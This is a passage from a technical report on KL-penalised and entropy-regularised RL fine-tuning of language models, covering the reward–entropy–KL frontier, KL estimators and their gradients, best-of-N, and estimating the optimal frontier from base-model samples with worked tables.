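One of Dymetman's examples shows how the KL penalty and the entropy bonus combine. The KL divergence from a policy to the uniform distribution over k responses is log k minus the policy's entropy. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution, so the two controls pull the policy towards different references. Together they act like a single KL penalty of strength β+η whose reference is the flattened base model π_s.

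The expression for J also shows that if a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by ε, its reverse KL from π_opt is exactly ε/(β+η). With β = 0.1 and no entropy bonus, a shortfall of 0.01 means a reverse KL of 0.1 nats. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a related bound for training with a fixed limit on KL. Any method that stays within the limit and earns nearly the best possible reward must produce nearly the same distribution.

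Now suppose that A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0.

| β | η | A | B | C | Reward | Entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0.000005 | 1.000 | 0.530 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.348 | 0.0017 | 0.998 | 0.658 | 0.138 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.652 | 0.348 | 0.000011 | 1.000 | 0.647 | 0.147 |
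| 0.238 | 0 | 0.776 | 0.222 | 0.0017 | 0.998 | 0.541 | 0.097 |
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.0017 | 0.998 | 0.704 | 0.281 |

With β = 0.1 and η = 0, the wrong answer almost disappears, but A remains 3.5 times as likely as B, just as in the base model. A KL penalty alone preserves that ratio at any strength. Adding η = 0.1 halves the exponent s and reduces the ratio to the square root of 3.5, or about 1.9.

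The same change also makes the wrong answer about 330 times as likely, though it is still rare. This happens mainly because η weakens the influence of the reward. The factor that separates a correct answer from a wrong one falls from exp(1/0.1), about 22,000, to exp(1/0.2), about 148. A developer can flatten the policy without this side effect by raising η and lowering β by the same amount. With both at 0.05, the ratio of A to B is again 1.9, and the wrong answer has a probability of only 0.000011, but the policy is slightly farther from the base model.

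Three policies in the table have the same reward, 0.998. The one trained with β alone is closest to the base model but has the least entropy, and the one trained with η alone has the most entropy but is furthest from the base model, so none of the three dominates another.

### The same formula in published work

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the objective differently. They split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own weight:

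E_π[r(y)] + α H(π) − β E_π[−log π_ref(y)]

The last average is the cross-entropy to the reference. Their α combines the entropy term inside the KL penalty with the separate entropy bonus, so it equals β+η in the notation used here. Their optimal policy is π_ref^(β/α) exp(r/α), rescaled to sum to 1. An intermediate step in their appendix has the wrong sign, but the final formula is correct.

Other researchers have reached this formula from different starting points. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds an entropy bonus to a KL penalty for agents that fix software over several turns. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) maximises entropy subject to a minimum reward and a maximum KL. *FERPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, uses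 the policy that gathered the training data as its reference. The table translates their symbols.

| Work | β | η | β + η | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | β | α − β | α | β/α |
| Yu and colleagues | γ | λ | ζ | γ/ζ |
| Pan and colleagues | λ₂/λ₁ | 1/λ₁ | (λ₂+1)/λ₁ | λ₂/(λ₂+1) |
| *FERPO* | λ | τ | τ + λ | λ/(τ+λ) |

The effects of β and η depend on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving both coefficients. In the reward model that Slocum and colleagues use, the difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two responses, so the odds are 4 to 1, and the reference gives both equally often. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so the policy gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.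 With α = 1, it would give that choice 80% of the time, matching the raters.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to the KL penalty, but judging by their formula, the likely cause is that the penalty is too weak. Setting β = 1 with no separate bonus also gives α = 1, so it stops the exaggeration too, but the reference then has its full influence on the policy. If the reference gave two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and raters preferred the second by 4 to 1, the policy would still give the first 69% of the time. With separate coefficients, α can be 1 while β stays at 0.1, and the policy would then give the first response only 24% of the time.

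### Why the weighted sum reaches every point

The formula gives the best policy for each pair of coefficients, and every point on the frontier corresponds to some pair. In some problems with several goals, a weighted sum misses part of the frontier whatever the weights, but that cannot happen here because any two policies can be mixed.

Take two policies and toss a coin to decide which of them will write the whole response. The mixture is itself a probability distribution over responses, so the ideal learner can represent it. Its measures compare with those of the original two as follows:

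- Its expected reward is exactly the average of the two, because expected reward is linear in π.
- Its entropy is at least the average, because entropy is concave.
- Its KL from the base model is at most the average, because KL is convex.

We can plot each policy as a point with three coordinates, reward, entropy and minus KL, so that higher is better on each. We then add every point that some policy matches or beats on all three. Because of the mixing property, the resulting solid is convex, meaning it has no dents.

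By a standard theorem of geometry, a plane can touch a convex solid at any point of its boundary, with the whole solid on one side. A frontier policy lies on the boundary because no policy improves on it. The plane that touches the solid there gives three nonnegative weights for which this policy has the highest weighted sum of reward, entropy and minus KL. Dividing by the weight on reward turns the other two into η and β.

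The division fails if the weight on reward is zero. The frontier policy is then one of the flattened base models π_s from the case without a reward, and the learner approaches it as β and η both become very large. As β and η both approach zero, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, and the ratio of β to η determines how it splits its probability among them.

Conversely, if training maximises the objective exactly, every setting of the two controls with β+η > 0 gives a policy on the frontier. The objective has only one maximiser, and a different policy that dominated it would have to score at least as high, which is impossible. Many of these policies may still be undesirable.

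With β alone, s is always 1, and the solutions form a curve. Yang and colleagues draw this curve for a reference that gives three outcomes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The curve starts at the reference and moves towards the outcome with the highest reward. Every policy on such a curve is on the frontier, so training with a KL penalty alone is efficient for an ideal learner. But the curve is only one edge of the frontier, containing the policies closest to the base model for the reward they earn. With η alone, s is 0, and the solutions form another edge, containing the policies with the most entropy for their reward.

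β and η cover the two-dimensional surface between these edges. The surface is two-dimensional no matter how many responses there are, because the formula has only two free parameters. It shrinks to a curve in a few special cases, such as when the base model is uniform or when all responses earn the same reward.

A developer may prefer to set limits on reward and KL instead of choosing β and η, but the limits must be loose enough to allow a policy with higher entropy. Pan and colleagues set theirs at the reward and KL of the policy that a KL penalty alone would produce. Yang and colleagues' uniqueness result implies that no other policy earns that much reward within that KL limit, so entropy cannot increase. In the three-answer example, raising the permitted KL from 0.105 to 0.147 nats and allowing reward to fall by 0.000006 lets entropy rise from 0.530 to 0.647 nats.

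### Why a higher sampling temperature is not the same

For a fixed β, adding an entropy bonus raises the whole KL-only solution to the power s. Slocum and colleagues therefore call α/β, which equals 1/s, a global temperature. Ordinary temperature scaling is applied token by token, which Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call myopic in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) compares the two with a small model that writes two tokens, each either a or b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After an a, the next token is a with probability 0.9. After a b, the next token is equally likely to be a or b. The paper uses this model to study sharpening, but the model works equally well for flattening, with s = 0.5 for whole responses and T = 2 for single tokens.

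| Response | Base model | Whole responses, s = 0.5 | Single tokens, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| ab | 0.060 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| ba | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.225 |
| bb | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.225 |
| all that start with b | 0.400 | 0.477 | 0.449 |

Ordinary temperature weights the two possible first tokens by √0.6 and √0.4. Flattening whole responses also multiplies each weight by the sum of the square roots of the probabilities that follow, which is √0.9 + √0.1 = 1.26 after an a and √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41 after a b. The first token b gains more because its continuations are more evenly spread. *Power-SMC* (2026) gives the general reason: temperature normalizes the probabilities at every token, while a power of the whole distribution is normalized only once, over complete responses.

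Sharpening works in the opposite direction. In *Sharpen Without Search*, squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives those that start with b a total probability of 0.213, compared with 0.308 when each token is sampled at a temperature of one half. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that sharpening whole responses favours tokens with a few very likely continuations. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, constructs a model in which the two kinds of sharpening favour different first tokens.

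The same can happen with flattening. Suppose token a has probability 0.6 and only one possible continuation, while token b has probability 0.4 and two equally likely continuations. Flattening whole responses with s = 0.5 makes b the more likely first token, with a probability of 0.54. No positive temperature can do this, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens by probability at a given step.

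A higher temperature can even reduce sequence entropy. Mattei and Loureiro warn that entropy need not rise with temperature in a language model, although it always does for a single distribution. Suppose a model starts with b 90% of the time, followed by one of 1,000 equally likely continuations, and otherwise starts with a, which has only one continuation. At T = 2, the probability of starting with a rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and sequence entropy falls from 6.54 to 5.74 nats. Flattening whole responses with s = 0.5 instead raises sequence entropy from 6.54 to 6.89 nats.

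Unlike raising the whole distribution to a positive power, temperature can also change which complete responses are most likely. So raising the temperature of a policy trained with β alone does not generally give the policy that training with both β and η would produce, and the result may lie inside the frontier.

### Where the result stops

The proof covers only sequence entropy, and flattening can reduce other kinds of diversity. Suppose a base model tells two jokes equally often, one in 1,000 equally likely wordings and the other in 10. With s = 0.5 and no difference in reward, the probability of the joke with more wordings rises from 50% to 91%. Sequence entropy rises from 5.30 to 6.79 nats, but class entropy, measured over the two jokes, falls from 0.69 to 0.30 nats.

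The same effect can make errors much more common. In general, if a group of m equally likely responses has total probability P under the base model, flattening gives the group a weight of P^s m^(1−s). In the three-answer example, suppose the wrong answer's probability of 0.1 were spread over a million wrong responses. With β = η = 0.1, the policy would then be wrong 62% of the time rather than 0.17%. With β = 0.1 and η = 0, it would still be wrong only 0.0005% of the time, because a KL penalty alone treats a group the same however many responses it contains. There are far more ways to write nonsense than to write a good answer, so an entropy bonus over whole responses needs a reward that clearly separates the two.

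The result also assumes that the reference is the base model. If the reference is a fine-tuned model, the formula gives powers of π_ref, while the frontier for fidelity to the base model consists of reweighted powers of π0. In general, no setting of β and η makes the two match. A response that fine-tuning has made extremely rare remains rare unless s is small or the response has a high reward.

A real network may also be unable to represent a mixture of two policies that it can represent separately. Its attainable set can then have dents, and a weighted sum will skip any frontier point inside one. Suppose a network can reach only these three policies, all with the same reward:

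| Policy | Reverse KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | 1 | 5 |
| N2 | 4 | 6 |
| N3 | 5 | 9 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the network's frontier. But N2 scores higher than N1 only if η is more than three times β, and higher than N3 only if β is more than three times η. No pair of coefficients satisfies both conditions, so training never selects N2. A developer could instead keep both N1 and N3, sending a random quarter of requests to N1 and the rest to N3. This combination would have a KL of at most 4 and an entropy of at least 8, which dominates N2.

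The same coefficients usually apply to every prompt. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that, with a KL penalty alone, the objective separates into an independent problem for each prompt. It still separates after adding an entropy bonus averaged over prompts. Varying one shared pair of coefficients can therefore reach every point on the frontier for reward, entropy and KL averaged over prompts, but it cannot set a separate minimum of diversity for each prompt.

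Suppose a developer wants at least 0.6 nats of entropy on every prompt. With β = η = 0.1, the three-answer prompt has 0.658 nats. But a second prompt, with three equally good answers that have base probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, has only 0.267 nats. Raising its entropy to 0.6 nats requires an η of about 0.21. Using that η on the first prompt too, which already met the minimum, raises its error rate from 0.17% to 1.3%. Meeting the minimum on both prompts without those extra errors requires a separate η for each.

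## Estimating the measures and the ideal frontier from samples

The formulas for entropy, KL and the frontier sum over every possible response, and a language model has far too many to list. A developer instead has a sample of responses to each prompt, with the log-probability of each response under one or more models. This is enough to estimate entropy and KL well, and part of the ideal frontier before any training.

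### Entropy and KL from log-probabilities

Sequence entropy is the expected value of −log π(y) over the policy's own responses, so averaging −log π(y) over n sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of −log π(y) divided by √n. If the standard deviation is 15 nats, 100 samples give a standard error of 1.5 nats.

The log-probabilities must come from the same distribution as the samples. If the software samples at temperature 0.7 but reports log-probabilities at temperature 1, the average negative log-probability estimates a cross-entropy between the two distributions, not the entropy of either.

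Reverse KL is the average of ℓ(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. Three per-sample estimators of it are common, usually called k1, k2 and k3. John Schulman popularised k2 and k3 in an informal note. The table applies all three to the earlier example, in which the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the true reverse KL is 0.037.

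| Estimator | Formula | Value at A | Value at B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ℓ | 0.118 | −0.693 | 0.037 | 0.243 |
| k2 | ℓ²/2 | 0.007 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| k3 | ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1 | 0.007 | 0.307 | 0.037 | 0.090 |

k1 is unbiased but noisy, and a small sample can even give a negative estimate of a quantity that is never negative. k2 is steadier but biased, so its error stops shrinking once the sample is large. k3 adds a term to k1 that averages zero and tends to cancel k1's fluctuations. It is unbiased and never negative. To get a standard error of 10% in this example takes about 4,400 samples with k1 and about 600 with k3. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the same pattern in simulations. k2 and k3 both beat k1 on small samples, and k2 fell behind on large ones.

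k3 can fail badly, however, when the policy has lost variety. Its extra term averages zero only if the policy gives some probability to everything that the reference gives. Take a policy that always answers A. Its reverse KL is 0.223, and k1 returns exactly that, but k3 returns 0.223 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.023, which makes the collapsed policy look ten times closer to the reference than it is.

A policy that has almost dropped a response causes nearly the same error. Suppose the reference gives A and B equally often and the policy gives B once in a thousand responses. The true KL is 0.685. A sample of 100 responses from the policy has a 90% chance of containing no B, and in that case k1 gives 0.692 while k3 gives 0.193. The k3 estimate is too low because the sample lacks B, for which k3 is 493. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows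 that k3's variance can be unbounded and is not guaranteed to be lower than k1's. k3 alone is therefore unreliable for detecting lost variety.

### Summing over the vocabulary

At each step, a language model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary, but k1, k2 and k3 use only the probabilities of the token it sampled. Amini and colleagues use all of them. For each sampled response, they compute the exact KL between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions at every position and add these up, then average the sums over the samples. The only remaining randomness is in which responses the policy generates. They prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than k1's. The estimate also can't be negative, because it averages sums of KL divergences, which are never negative.

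If a response consists of 100 independent tokens, each with the probabilities from the A and B example, the true reverse KL is 3.67 nats.

| Estimate from one response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| k1 | 2.43 |
| k3 at each token, then summed | 0.90 |
| k3 on the whole response | 194 |
| exact KL at each token, then summed | 0 |

The exact sum has no error here because the tokens are independent, but in real text some error remains. The table also shows why k3 should be computed per token. For a whole response, exp(−ℓ) is a product of 100 ratios, and it is enormous for a few rare responses.

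Amini and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. The method gave the most stable estimates of those they compared. They also derived a matching estimate of the gradient. Models trained with it were on the observed frontier between reward and KL more often than models trained with the sampled version.

The same approach works for sequence entropy, by adding up the exact next-token entropies along each sampled response. The approach requires the full next-token distributions from both models, which many commercial interfaces don't return.

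### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

Estimating KL for a report and penalising it during training are different tasks. Many implementations compute k1 or k3 on the sampled tokens, add it to the loss, and differentiate it automatically. Tang and Munos show that this generally gives the wrong gradient, and they cite well-known open-source training libraries and the published pseudocode for GRPO as examples.

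The reason is that a change in the policy affects the KL through both the log ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate captures only the change in the log ratio, because it treats the sample as fixed.

In the A and B example, raising the probability of A slightly from 0.9 increases reverse KL at a rate of 0.811. The averages of the three differentiated estimators are:

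- k1 gives 0, so the penalty adds noise but does not pull the policy towards the reference.
- k2 gives 0.811, which is correct even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.
- k3 gives 1.111, which is the rate at which forward KL increases.

Papers differ on which KL they call forward, so it is safer to check the formula than the name. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref || π) the reverse KL, while *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which derives the same three results, calls it the forward KL, as this report does.

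Near the reference the two divergences have almost the same gradient, so the mistake with k3 does little harm. Tang and Munos found that the choice mattered for language models when the KL was large. With a reward, k3 also leads to a different final policy:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference is right 90% of the time, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β = 0.1. A true reverse KL penalty would leave the policy wrong 0.0005% of the time. Differentiating k3 would leave it wrong 0.9% of the time, about 1,800 times as often. Such a run does not aim at the frontier derived for β and η, whatever values the developer chooses.

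Long responses add another problem. An early token affects which text comes later, and so affects the KL of later tokens. Loss functions that treat each token separately ignore this effect. Tang and Munos give the full gradient, using ℓₛ for the log ratio of token s:

Σₜ (Σ_{s≥t} ℓₛ) ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Each token's update depends on the log ratios from that token to the end of the response. PPO-based preference training usually subtracts the log ratio from the reward, which in principle has this effect because the algorithm then treats the log ratio as a fixed score.

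*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an estimator in the training library verl that combines k3's value with k2's gradient. The paper also warns that k2's gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older copy of the policy, though generally less than the other estimators' gradients do. For diffusion language models, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only k2 made training stable and effective.

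A simple test for the worst case is to start the policy away from the reference, set the reward to zero and train with the penalty alone. The KL should fall. In Tang and Munos's simulations, it rose when they differentiated k1, because the policy drifted at random. When they differentiated k3, it fell, but more slowly, so the test does not detect that error.

### Diversity scores that grow with the sample

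Averages of log-probabilities are unbiased at any sample size, but diversity scores based on counts or similarities are not. To estimate class entropy, a developer usually sorts n responses into classes and computes the entropy of the observed shares. This plug-in estimate is too low on average because a small sample misses rare classes. For r classes and a large n, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats.

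The table gives the average plug-in estimate for three imaginary policies.

| Policy | True class entropy | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 8 equally likely jokes | 2.08 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| Q: 20 equally likely jokes | 3.00 | 2.01 | 2.90 |
| R: one joke half the time, otherwise one of 1,000 rare jokes | 4.15 | 1.47 | 2.63 |

If a developer sampled P 100 times and Q only ten times, P would seem slightly more varied than Q. Equal sample counts fix that comparison, but they do not always give the right order. R is the most varied of the three, yet it looks the least varied with ten samples each, and with 100 it overtakes P but not Q. A small sample mostly reflects how evenly the common answers are spread.

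*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) proves a similar result for the Vendi score, which is based on the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. The expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows. For three large image collections, the score was still rising clearly at 20,000 images, the most for which they could compute it exactly. Their evidence comes from images and synthetic data, but the proof also applies to text. They compare generators with real data by plotting the score against sample size for both, and such plots would also reveal a case like R.

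If the samples already exist in unequal numbers, the larger set can be cut down. For the number of distinct answers there is an exact formula, so no random subsets are needed. If class c appears n_c times among n samples, the expected number of distinct classes among k of them is:

Σ_c [1 − C(n − n_c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose 16 samples fall into classes of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. They contain five distinct answers, but ten of them would contain only 4.1 on average, and 4.1 is the number to compare with a model that was sampled ten times. Coverage works the same way. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

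### The ideal frontier before training

These estimates place a trained policy on the trade-off plot. To judge that policy, a developer also needs to know how good it could have been. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, Apple, 2026) shows how to estimate this for a KL penalty alone, using only samples from the model before training and those samples' rewards.

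They start from the known optimal policy, π0 reweighted by exp(r/β). (Their symbol for the KL coefficient β is λ.) Taking logarithms gives:

log π_opt(y) − log π0(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

Averaging both sides over the optimal policy's responses gives the reverse KL on the left. Averaging over the base model's responses gives minus the forward KL. Subtracting one equation from the other removes log Z and leaves the gain in expected reward:

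gain = β [KL(π_opt || π0) + KL(π0 || π_opt)]

This is exact, but both divergences involve the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance over the base model's responses:

gain = Cov₀(r, exp(r/β)/Z), where Z = E₀[exp(r/β)]

The second quantity in the covariance is the factor by which the optimal policy changes each response's probability. Everything in the formula can now be estimated from base-model samples. Given rewards r₁ to rₙ, define weights that sum to one:

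wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

The two estimators are then:

- gain ≈ Σ wᵢ rᵢ − (1/n) Σ rᵢ
- reverse KL ≈ (1/β) Σ wᵢ rᵢ − log [(1/n) Σ exp(rᵢ/β)]

We can check them with a base model that answers correctly 90% of the time, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.9e + 0.1 | 2.5465 |
| Accuracy of the optimal policy | 0.9e / Z | 0.9607 |
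| Gain | 0.9607 − 0.9 | 0.0607 |
| Reverse KL | 0.9607 − log Z | 0.0260 |
| Forward KL | log Z − 0.9 | 0.0347 |

The two divergences add up to the gain, as they should when β = 1. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of a right answer by 1.0675 and of a wrong one by 0.3927, so the covariance is also 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.0675 − 0.3927) = 0.0607. A real sample would add noise. For example, ten samples have a 35% chance of containing no wrong answer, in which case both estimates are zero.

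The same samples work for every value of β, so tracing the frontier requires no further sampling. Averaging the gain and the KL over prompts at each β gives the frontier when all prompts share one coefficient. We can also estimate how optimal training would change any other score, such as length or a second reward model's rating, by replacing rᵢ with that score in the gain formula but not in the weights. Summing the weights within each class of answers estimates the class probabilities under the optimal policy, from which we can estimate its class entropy.

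If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the exact formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a reward gain of σ√(2 KL). This matches earlier work, which found that the gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL, although they describe their formula as disproving that finding. For other distributions, the square-root law is an approximation that works best at small KL. In the example above, it gives a gain of 0.068, compared with the true 0.061.

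### How close best-of-N, PPO and GRPO come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the frontier for two tasks, with 10,000 samples per query and values of β from 0.01 to 10. For safety, they used the 7B model Zephyr with BeaverTails, a set of prompts written to elicit harmful answers. For summarisation, they used Pythia-1B with TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts. The paper calls both models base models, but both had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The frontier therefore shows fidelity to the fine-tuned reference policy rather than to the pretrained model.

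They compared it with PPO, GRPO and best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table shows the largest gain each method reached within the KL range that the estimated frontier covers. For PPO and GRPO, this is the best of 13 settings per method on BeaverTails and 15 on TL;DR.

| | BeaverTails | Share of limit | TL;DR | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | | 0.387 | |
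| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

The two best PPO runs on TL;DR were so noisy that the paper's main comparison omits them, and the next best reached 0.187, or 48% of the limit. The runs also reached their maximum gains at different KLs, and some levelled off before the end of the range, so their shares of the limit do not measure the shortfall at equal KL. The paper's curves show that shortfall, and both algorithms stayed well below the limit at every KL tested. These results do not establish whether the gap comes from the optimiser, the gradient estimate or the network.

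To place best-of-N on such a plot, one needs its KL from the model that supplies the samples. Many papers use this formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model, log N − (N − 1)/N, is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that N draws rarely contain duplicates. But if a model gives only two responses, equally often, and one has a higher reward, the KL of best-of-N never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula gives 3.6 nats at N = 100 and keeps growing with N. Plots that use the formula therefore make best-of-N look worse than it is.

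Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the probability ε of the chosen response under the original model:

(1 − ε)^N [log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) log [(1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε]

The new estimate approaches the usual formula when ε is tiny and −log ε when N is large. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it. It assumes that no two responses have the same reward, which is false when rewards only mark answers right or wrong. If the base model is right 90% of the time, best-of-2 is wrong 1% of the time, and its KL is 0.071 nats if ties are broken at random. The usual formula gives 0.193, as does the new estimate if every wording is rare.

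In that right-or-wrong case, best-of-N lies exactly on the frontier. It makes right answers more common without changing their relative probabilities, as a KL penalty does, and best-of-2 is the same policy as the optimum for β = 0.417. For other rewards, the match is usually approximate. Assuming that tokens are independent and the reward is a sum over tokens, Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N approaches the optimal policy for long responses if N is the exponential of the permitted KL. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend this to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They show that the divergence per token vanishes, but the total over a long response may still be large. They also find that, for continuous rewards without ties, the two policies are identical only if the shortfall from the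 best possible reward follows an exponential distribution.

Best-of-N is therefore a good benchmark for the KL penalty, but using it to answer users takes a lot of compute, since a KL of 8.2 nats requires 10,000 draws for every answer. Best-of-N also approximates only the edge of the frontier that β alone can reach, so it does not add the variety that an entropy bonus would.

### What n samples cannot show

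The estimated frontier stops at a KL that depends on the sample size, however far the true frontier extends. The estimator gives sample i a log ratio of rᵢ/β − log[(1/n) Σ exp(rⱼ/β)], which equals log(n wᵢ). The estimated KL is the weighted average of these:

Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) = log n − H(w)

The estimate cannot exceed log n, because H(w), the entropy of the weights, is never negative. This limit is 4.6 nats for 100 samples, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' curves, which use 10,000 samples per query, end at 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 7.96 for TL;DR.

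The curve becomes unreliable well before it ends. The usual warning sign is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. The error of a weighted average is roughly inversely proportional to its square root. It cannot exceed exp(H(w)), which is n times exp(−KL), using the estimated KL. With 10,000 samples, an estimated KL of 5 nats leaves an effective sample size of at most 67. At 9.14 nats, the end of the BeaverTails curve, the limit is 1.07, so the estimate for a typical prompt depends on a single response. Keeping the effective sample size above 100 takes at least 2,000 samples at 3 nats, 15,000 at 5 nats and 2.2 million at 10 nats.

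Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that 1,000 samples are generally enough, and their curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlap across most of the range. They also observe that smaller samples underestimate the achievable reward and truncate the curve, and that convergence is slow at small β.

This weakens one part of their evidence for best-of-N. As β falls, the weights concentrate on the highest-reward response among the 10,000, so the estimated limit approaches best-of-10,000. The maximum gains, 2.764 and 2.722, would therefore be nearly equal even if the true limit were much higher. The agreement at low and moderate KL is better evidence, because the estimate averages over many responses there. The finding that PPO and GRPO fall short of the limit still holds, because underestimating the limit can only make their shortfall look smaller.

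### Adding the entropy axis

The same reweighting extends to an entropy bonus. The optimal policy is then proportional to π0(y)^s exp(r(y)/(β+η)), with s = β/(β+η), so each base-model sample gets the weight:

vᵢ = π0(yᵢ)^(s−1) exp(rᵢ/(β+η))

Dividing by the sum gives new weights wᵢ, which estimate all three measures:

- gain ≈ Σ wᵢ rᵢ − (1/n) Σ rᵢ
- reverse KL ≈ Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ)
- sequence entropy ≈ −Σ wᵢ [log π0(yᵢ) + log(n wᵢ)]

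The earlier base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C is wrong. If β = η = 0.1 and 1,000 samples contain the answers in exactly those proportions, the weights sum to 0.651 for A, 0.348 for B and 0.0017 for C, matching the exact solution. The effective sample size is 827, so a real sample of this size would also give a good estimate, even though its proportions would differ somewhat from the base model's.

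Long responses are much harder. The factor π0(y)^(s−1) is the exponential of (1 − s) times −log π0(y), and −log π0(y) varies more between responses as they get longer. If it is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, and rewards are equal, the effective sample size is about n exp(−(1−s)²σ²). Suppose each token contributes independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, so that σ is 1.5 times the square root of the length. For 10,000 samples:

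| Tokens | σ | s = 0.99 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 | 9,944 | 5,698 | about 1 |
| 100 | 15 | 9,778 | 1,054 | about 1 |
| 400 | 30 | 9,139 | about 1 | about 1 |

For 400-token responses, even an entropy coefficient one ninth as large as β, which gives s = 0.9, makes the estimate useless. The flattened policy mostly writes text that the base model almost never produces, so the sample does not contain it. Differences in length also distort the weights. At one nat per token and s = 0.9, a response with 100 extra tokens gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight, so the longest samples dominate regardless of quality. The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high if the sample happens to contain none of the responses that would have had very large weights.

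One remedy is to sample from a model q that is closer to the target, such as the base model at a slightly higher temperature, and weight each sample y by π0(y)^s exp(r(y)/(β+η))/q(y). The mean of these weights estimates the constant Z, which is used to calculate the optimal policy's log-probability for each sample, and from those its KL and entropy. For questions with a short list of possible answers, a developer can compute every probability and avoid sampling.

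Near the base model, reweighting is unnecessary. If rewards are equal, lowering s slightly from 1 raises sequence entropy by about (1 − s)σ² and reverse KL by about (1 − s)²σ²/2. Estimating these changes requires only σ², the variance of the base model's log-probabilities. For the 400-token responses in the table, s = 0.99 would add about 9 nats of entropy and 0.045 nats of KL.

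## Sweeping the strength of the KL penalty

To trace the part of the frontier that a KL penalty can reach on its own, a developer trains the same model several times with different values of β. In theory, each run converges to the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), so a high enough β should bring back any variety that the reward removed. Variety did increase with β in most published sweeps, but it decreased in one, and in some the outputs collapsed at every value tried.

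### What β changes and what it leaves alone

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the optimal probabilities of two responses at a time. Taking the ratio cancels the normalising constant:

log [π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

The first term on the right depends only on the reference. In the second, β sets how much a difference in reward counts.

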